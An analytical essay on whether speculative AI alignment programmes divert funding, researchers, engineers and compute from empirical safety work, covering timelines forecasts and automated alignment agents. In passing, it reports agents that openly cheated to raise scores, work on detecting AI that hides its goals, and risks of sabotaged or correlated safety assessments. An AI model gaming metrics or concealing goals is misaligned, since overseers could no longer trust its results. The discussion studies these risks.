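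Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. One commenter, who has helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, objected that he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser replied that such organisations might want a wider range of funders, might be waiting for his staff to review them, or might have uses for the money that are good but not good enough. The last possibility is a shortage of projects that meet a high standard, which more grantmakers would not fix unless they found better projects.

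People with small projects have a harder time getting funding. Grantmaking.ai, a new scheme run by Manifund, had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Reviewers screened out 143, and the scheme funded 33 of the remaining 438, with an average grant of about $30,000. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applications in its first round. Some of the rejected projects were probably poor, but it is unlikely that more than nine in ten of them were.

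Coefficient Giving, by contrast, confirmed a grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. It took 12 days to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. To give away $160 million in grants of $30,000, it would have to choose more than 5,000 recipients. Large speculative programmes with well-known leaders use a lot of money but little of a grantmaker's time, so cancelling one would free few staff to review small empirical projects.

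The supply of money may not last. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger discussed a projection of roughly $40 billion a year in new philanthropy from shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of it would go to causes other than AI safety. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the sum depends on the value of those companies. If their shares fell sharply, q would fall too, because experimenters without funding would be looking for work, and each dollar spent on theory would take more away from empirical work. Resolution has only one funder so far and may later try to raise at least ten times its original target of $100–150 million.

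### Founders, research leaders and mentors

Resolution's founders admit they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. Part of that shortage is a lack of people for founding teams, which the founders say stops funders from using some of their money. Coefficient Giving has the same difficulty. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a search for people to start new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

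A speculative programme can have founders who are not theorists. Alex Holness-Tofts, one of Resolution's seven founders, ran strategy and operations for the Alignment Project. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, he had earlier built an automated headhunting service at 80,000 Hours that placed more than 50 people in AI safety and governance jobs. Someone with those skills could help an interpretability group grow just as well as a theoretical one. If he would otherwise have done that, empirical work has lost someone useful and hard to replace, even though he does no speculative research himself.

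However, at least four of the seven founders came from a group already working on a speculative agenda. Without Resolution, Daniel Murfet might have been leading research at Timaeus, where McAleese counted only eight people in 2025. A new speculative programme that recruits from an older one may weaken the older one more than it weakens empirical work.

Mentors are scarce for similar reasons. MATS interviewed employers and found that researchers who could supervise others were the hardest to hire. Muehlhauser reports the same problem among grantmakers. He has hired people straight from university who did very well, but says his organisation can take only a limited number of them before it needs more experienced managers.

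Losing a researcher who mentors does more damage over time than losing one who does not. Suppose a senior experimenter trains several newcomers each year, and one of them goes on to a career in empirical work only because of her training. If she joins a theoretical group and stops mentoring, empirical work loses her own research and one future researcher a year, which adds up to five people besides her after five years.

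Experienced researchers who change jobs might keep mentoring. Kirk and Alexandra Souly mentor for MATS while working at the AI Security Institute, and Holness-Tofts offers mentoring at MATS on founding organisations. Researchers are most likely to stop if their new employer wants all of their attention. Resolution plans to avoid recruits who need a lot of mentoring. This saves its senior staff time for research, but experienced people who join may train fewer beginners than they did before.

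Resolution's founders have suggested ways to limit the damage. The grant includes a small budget for funding other groups, and they hope to share the software they build for automating research. They also want other organisations to create positions for younger researchers with their own ideas. These measures could return some money and tools to the field, but they would not bring back a research leader who had left an empirical team.

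### Engineers

Theorists who work alone rarely compete with empirical teams for engineers, but Resolution does. Its *Research Engineer* listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board advertises salaries for office-based engineers from $236,000 for a junior to $930,000 for the most senior. The engineers build AI research assistants and scale up experiments, which are valuable skills at almost any safety team or AI company. The board also lists an alignment research job at OpenAI with a base salary of $250,000 to $445,000 plus shares. Resolution's top salary is higher, but OpenAI's shares could easily be worth more than the difference.

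A smaller non-profit would struggle to match these salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher pay, so it may end up funding both Resolution's offer to an engineer and an empirical group's counteroffer. Part of the extra money would then go into higher pay for people already in the field, as Goolsbee found had happened in American defence research.

Resolution may also be hiring much faster than its founders' two-year target requires. An AI-generated summary in the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* describes it as growing to more than 60 people in six months. That pace would leave little time to train people from outside the field.

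Good engineers are easier to replace than good research leaders, and speculative programmes that pay well could draw some of their engineers from capabilities work rather than from empirical safety teams.

### Computing power

Defenders of speculative programmes can reply that theory needs very little computing power, which was true of agent foundations for most of its history. A decision theorist can work for years with a whiteboard and a laptop, while an experimenter may need hundreds of specialised chips to train and test models.

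Theoretical alignment work is more likely to compete with empirical work for money and computing power once theorists use AI to do much of their research. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, which requires a huge number of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. It will also buy chips for small and medium-sized experiments, though it plans no large training runs. Gillen explains that even its agent foundations team joined partly to find out whether AI could speed up its work. An AI system that searches for proofs all day can be as expensive to run as one that tests language models.

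Buying tokens probably does not prevent anyone else from buying them. AI companies sell to millions of customers, and a non-profit that spent $20 million a year would be too small to affect the price. The loss to empirical work would come from the money spent, which the formula already counts in M. Donated computing power may not be interchangeable between the two kinds of research. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and a group working on the foundations of game theory would be unlikely to qualify for much of it.

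Research groups could compete more directly for access to unreleased models. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold some of their best models from the public for long periods and share them only with outside groups that have strong security. If a company will work with only two such groups and Resolution is one of them, an empirical group may have to use an older model. A large organisation has an advantage because it can spread the cost of security over many projects. Resolution would like to share its tools with other organisations but does not yet know how to do that without weakening its security.

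### Two programmes compared

Two invented programmes show how much these inputs can matter. One employs ten mathematicians like the one in the earlier example and has a budget of $3 million a year. The other employs five mathematicians and four engineers like those described earlier, plus an experienced research leader. It spends $8 million a year because it pays more and buys computing power. Without the programme, the leader would have had an 80% chance of leading empirical work worth three typical hires (d = 0.8, r = 3). In both cases, the funder would otherwise have spent half the budget on experiments.

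If people are scarce, the next candidate for the leader's job makes up only a fifth of the loss (k = 0.2), the others keep their earlier values, and an extra year of empirical work costs $5 million. If money is scarce, good candidates are waiting for every job, so k is 0.9 for everyone and an extra year costs $500,000.

| Yearly loss to empirical work | Ten mathematicians | Mixed programme |
|---|---|---|
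| People scarce: through staff | 0.6E | 4.8E |
| People scarce: through money | 0.3E | 0.8E |
| **People scarce: total** | **0.9E** | **5.6E** |
| Money scarce: through staff | 0.1E | 0.6E |
| Money scarce: through money | 3.0E | 8.0E |
| **Money scarce: total** | **3.1E** | **8.6E** |

When money is scarce, nearly all the harm either programme does to empirical work comes from the money it spends, and it matters little whether its theorists could have run experiments. Critics would have a good case even against a group of pure mathematicians. But most of the evidence from large funders in 2026 suggests a shortage of people, at least for established organisations. In that situation, ten mathematicians together take less than one typical researcher-year away from empirical work.

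The mixed programme costs six times as much when people are scarce. The research leader alone accounts for 1.9E, which is a third of the total and as much as 32 mathematicians. The charge that speculative programmes take researchers away from empirical work is therefore strongest for people who can found organisations, lead research and train others. Engineers come next, since the programme's four engineers together account for 2.6E.

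A programme like Resolution can offset much of this loss by running useful experiments. If the engineers and the leader spent half their time on experiments as good as those they would have run elsewhere, they would add 3.3E a year, and the net loss would fall from 5.6E to 2.3E. The loss would be smaller still if the leader had come from another theoretical group, as Murfet did.

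## How short timelines and AI researchers change what is scarce

Critics who call empirical safety work urgent usually mean that advanced AI may be close. If it arrives in a year or two, a theorist who starts retraining now will have little time left to run experiments, and a theory that takes ten years to develop won't be ready. AI systems have also started to do alignment research, which could make some researchers' skills much less scarce than they were in 2024 or 2025.

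### Retraining with two years left or ten

Suppose a theorist spends a year learning experimental work, produces nothing during that year, and then does as well as a typical hire. If human research can affect how advanced AI turns out for only two more years, she contributes one year of experiments and her average r is 0.5. If there are ten years left, she contributes nine and her average r is 0.9.

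How much she loses by switching depends on when her theory would have become useful. Some theory helps experimenters while it is being developed. In the table, this kind is worth 0.6E a year, where E is the value of a typical year of empirical work. Slow theory is worth nothing for six years, and then has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 120E, which gives it an expected value of 12E.

| | Two years left | Ten years left |
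|---|---|---|
| Retrain and run experiments | 1E | 9E |
| Stay in theory that pays off steadily | 1.2E | 6E |
| Stay in slow theory | 0 | 12E |

With two years left, a researcher whose theory steadily produces useful results should continue, while one whose theory is slow to produce them should retrain. With ten years left, the first should retrain and the second should continue. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to move people out of agent foundations if that work is as slow as its critics think, but a poor reason to move someone whose mathematics already helps people study current models.

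Nobody knows how much time is left. If p is the probability that two years remain and 1 − p the probability that ten do, retraining is worth (9 − 8p)E and staying in slow theory is worth (12 − 12p)E. The two are equal when p is 0.75. A slow theorist who puts the chance of a two-year horizon at 65% should still stay, because she would lose 3E by leaving if ten years remain and only E by staying if two remain. Waiting a year for better information is also risky, because if the short forecast proves right, retraining will take up all the time that remains.

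The result depends on how long she takes to retrain. With good coding agents, she might need only three months, and could then contribute 1.75E over two years. That would justify leaving the steady theory too.

Short timelines strengthen the critics' case most for recruits who can already run experiments, because nobody has time to train a replacement. If k, the share of the loss that the next candidate makes up, fell to zero, the yearly loss from recruiting the engineer in the earlier example would rise from 0.648E to 0.72E. The mathematician's r of 0.5 might apply only after a year of retraining, so it would average 0.25 over two years. Even with no replacement, the loss from recruiting the mathematician would then be 0.05E, slightly less than before.

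### How soon advanced AI may arrive

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. If that happens, a theorist who began a year's retraining in December 2026 would finish just as human experts were becoming unnecessary.

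Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

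Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters' methods also give different dates for the superhuman researcher, from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that Anthropic has probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which could explain as much of the acceleration as AI's own work. He also distrusts staff polls in which people reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best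 models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

These figures matter both for timelines and for the criticism that speculative programmes take researchers away from empirical work. If AI makes researchers seven times faster, it already does most of the work that used to take up experimenters' time, but if it makes them 1.3 times faster, companies still depend heavily on the kind of people critics want to move.

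Other forecasts fall on both sides. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Both men's employers benefit from such expectations. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) doubts that AI will improve itself so rapidly.

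Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions, so there is no simple way to correct for their errors. Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as "AI 2027" had predicted, an estimate that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later raised to 75% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Most other people expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the public, professional forecasters and AI experts had all underestimated it.

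The forecast dates also move quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one member's median date for a fully automated programmer forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecasts in August, and the November revision followed less than three months later. A theorist who spends a year retraining could easily see the expected date move by more than a year before she finishes. Mowshowitz advises distrusting any plan that fails if superintelligence arrives in 2027, and any plan that fails if it doesn't. For a research field, that probably means keeping some people in slow work.

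### Research that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, distinguishes research that many people can do in parallel from research that they have to do in sequence. Many researchers can study AI models at the same time, each observing a different behaviour. But if alignment depends on finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, one person may have to finish rebuilding the old concepts before anyone can see the next problem. Soares compares this to Einstein's work on general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's on algebraic geometry. A field may even have to wait for a new generation, whose members learn the old framework but are young enough to replace it.

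In Soares's toy model, the sequential part of alignment takes 25 years and human-level AI is 26 years away. Any work that brings AI forward by two years then leaves too little time for the sequential part, even if it also completes all 900 researcher-years of the parallel part. He was criticising capabilities researchers who justify their work by saying that more powerful AI will give alignment researchers something better to study.

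The distinction also applies to recruitment. If a safety test takes 60 researcher-years and researchers can divide the work freely, 30 of them will finish it in two years and 60 in one. If a theory takes ten years of successive steps, it will take about ten years with either number. Hiring more people later would speed up the test but not the theory. Anyone who wants the theory in 2036 therefore has to employ theorists in 2026, even though an extra experimenter would look more useful then.

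Critics can accept all of this and use it to argue against theory. If advanced AI arrives in two years, a theory that needs ten years of work will not be finished in time no matter who works on it, but next year's experiments could still change how companies train their models. The more strictly sequential the work is, the stronger this objection is. Soares seems to have accepted much of this objection in practice, since he has turned from theory to campaigning for a halt to AI development.

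A pause in AI development would give theorists the years they need. Lifland and colleagues also want developers to pause or slow down, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Any estimate of the value of slow theoretical work should therefore include the chance that governments or companies impose a delay. If that chance is one in five, p in the earlier calculation can be at most 0.8, however short timelines would otherwise be.

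AI could also make sequential work faster. A system that reasoned ten times as fast as a person could in principle do ten years of sequential work in one year. The first two years of a ten-year programme would then have some value if, as Manheim suggests it might, AI could finish a half-developed theory. This depends on AI taking each step well, and on somebody noticing if it takes a wrong one.

### AI agents that run alignment experiments

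AI agents can already do some empirical alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, including deception, flattering users and obeying disguised harmful requests. The experiment used small open models with about two to seven billion parameters.

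For each failure, four AI agents reviewed the existing research. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their scores and code so they could build on each other's work. Another AI read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

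The score for each test was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means that the method removed the whole failure, as far as the test could measure it. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method scores 0.8 on one test and 0.2 on another, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.4. If it scores zero on either, the geometric mean is zero.

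Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents improved the models on all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on a test they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, and on average the agents overtook the humans within six and a half hours. On deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

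The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and refine their ideas and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest. The difference in cost is easier to interpret. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs $960, excluding chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200.

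Iterators, the people safety teams most wanted to hire in 2024, do this kind of work. If agents can do much of it, an AI system may replace an experimenter who joins a theoretical programme. With k at 0.6 instead of 0.1, recruiting the engineer would reduce empirical work by 0.288E a year, less than half the earlier figure.

But people had to choose the failures and the tests. When the agents worked on only one test for a failure, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, so a poor set of tests would have produced methods that looked better than they were. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they are measurable. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a highly capable AI system would stay honest once people could no longer check its work.

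### Judging which research is worth doing

Somebody still has to decide which projects deserve time and computing power. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make such decisions. Experienced safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers said they were strongly confident in their judgements. It estimated that an experienced human would choose the preferred proposal in 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%.

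Guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, someone guessing would still score 60% or more about once in 25 attempts, so the result is only weak evidence that the model could judge proposals at all.

The scores may underestimate both people and AI. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* calculated that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. A model can also agree with experienced researchers and still be wrong. If Wentworth is correct that most of the field chooses problems because they are easy, a model with a perfect score would have learned to choose easy problems too.

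Baig and colleagues used only proposals for empirical work, so their results show a human advantage in choosing experiments. However, Chen and colleagues also found that 30 teams of agents given a human idea to start from did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. Those agents got a score after each short experiment, though, so they could try a poor idea and move on. Good judgement matters more when a project takes six months, or when no test can show whether it worked.

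Researchers at Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that supports AI safety work, had trouble understanding what their agents had done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, with explanations full of jargon. People who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated openly to raise a score, and the score often didn't measure what the researchers wanted to know. An experienced researcher using such agents might spend less time running experiments but more time working out whether the results mean anything.

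### If AI automates experiments first

Automation can make experimental labour plentiful and still leave a need for human experimenters. Suppose AI does 80% of a researcher's work instantly. The other 20% still takes as long as before, so output can rise at most fivefold. For a tenfold rise, AI would have to do 90% of the work.

Participants in the discussion of *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* disagreed about how large that share is. One thought that AI that can complete week-long machine-learning tasks, but has no interesting ideas of its own, could speed up safety work by five to ten times. Another replied that people often have to understand the details of an experiment to learn anything from it, and that correcting the AI's mistakes also takes time. He also doubted that such tasks make up most of alignment, because he thinks people must first deeply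 understand intelligence and agency.

If AI does most experimental work before it can do much theory, the objection that speculative programmes take researchers away from empirical work becomes weaker. An extra theorist who learned to run experiments would be competing with agents that cost $4 an hour, but no comparable agent could do her theoretical work. In the formula, k rises for empirical work and S stays the same.

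In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that human researchers are slow and scarce, and aims for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. His plan starts by automating empirical work and using it to test methods of evaluating harder research, such as ways to look inside models or detect AI that is hiding its goals. Those methods could then help people decide whether to trust AI with questions that experiments can't settle.

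Critics could use the same plan to argue for moving theorists now. If people will soon hand much of alignment to AI, the most valuable human research may be whatever makes that AI trustworthy, and the year before the handover would be worth far more than a typical E. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* makes a case of this kind. It argues that developers need AI agents that are about as capable as human researchers, mostly try to do their job, and keep trying as the work gets harder. Those agents could then work on problems that people never solved. The paper therefore recommends that safety researchers concentrate on experiments that detect and prevent serious misalignment in such agents.

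This is a better argument from urgency than a simple appeal to short timelines, because it explains why theory can wait. But it depends on people being able to recognise good research when an AI system produces it. One critic of the proposal worried about "slop", work that looks good but has subtle faults. He found that checking AI-written mathematics and complicated code often took longer than writing them himself. If alignment theory is as hard to check, a field that sent all its theorists to run experiments might have nobody left who could check the AI's theory.

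Honest agents could also mislead people by accident. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research could produce a badly mistaken safety assessment even if no AI was trying to sabotage it. Developers would have to combine many results into one estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe. According to the paper, errors in those results will tend to occur together, because the agents share training data and the studies share assumptions and methods.

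Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but if they rely on the same false assumption, that rises to one time in ten. Adding more agents of the same kind wouldn't help much. A theorist with different training might notice the assumption, although human researchers share biases too.

### If AI automates proofs as well

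AI could end the shortage of theorists as quickly as the shortage of experimenters. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts without a person reading each one. Resolution cites the disproof of the unit distance conjecture as a sign that automated mathematical research has become possible.

Its founders think theory makes automation safer as well as faster. An AI-generated idea would have to pass both a mathematical check and an experimental one, and each may catch errors that the other misses. They hope this will let a few people supervise many agents. They concede that the plan may not work in time, even if none of the agents is deceptive, and that a proof about a simplified model still needs experiments to support it.

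They also suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A computer can confirm that a theorem about self-modifying agents follows from its assumptions, but it can't confirm that the theorem's definition of "agent" fits the AI systems companies will build. Formal verification has the same problem, since people would still have to judge whether the specification and the model of the world are right.

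Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that experiments and formal methods can do little to evaluate. By this definition, relativity does not count, despite its new concepts, because measurements could test it. He expects commercial pressure to help solve the problem of evaluating AI research that resembles ordinary science, but is less hopeful about questions closer to philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people have a poor record of recognising the right answer.

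One reader objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. He had found two measurements of how quickly brain cells reabsorb certain chemical signals, one about ten times the other. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both numbers. He thought they differed because one team had made a false assumption about what it was measuring. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests such an explanation, scientists can usually test it. The reader disagreed, arguing that people can usually check a missing idea that an AI system points out, but can't verify its report that nothing is missing.

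These arguments suggest that AI may automate the measurable parts of both empirical work and theory, rather than simply taking over empirical work first and theory afterwards. Those parts include training a model to improve a score and proving a theorem that somebody has already stated. People would then be needed longest to decide what to measure, choose definitions and recognise when a successful result doesn't answer the original question.

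If AI agents did most of the experimental work, speculative programmes would hold back empirical research mainly by recruiting people who can check results. Suppose agents complete 100 empirical projects a month, and a team has three people who can each check ten. The team gets 30 reliable results a month. Doubling the number of agents would not increase that total, but if one of the three left to supervise automated theory, it would fall to 20. A newly recruited mathematician who couldn't yet judge experiments could work on theory without reducing it.

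Computing power would also matter more. Chen and colleagues' 150 or so attempts on each failure took only about 75 hours of training on one chip, because the models were small. If training time rose in proportion to model size, the same search on a model 100 times larger would take about 7,500 hours. Agents searching for proofs would need a lot of computing power too, and a funder with a fixed budget would have to choose between the two kinds of search. The funder would need to judge which results were worth having, and even the best model that Baig and colleagues tested was worse than experienced researchers at judging empirical proposals.
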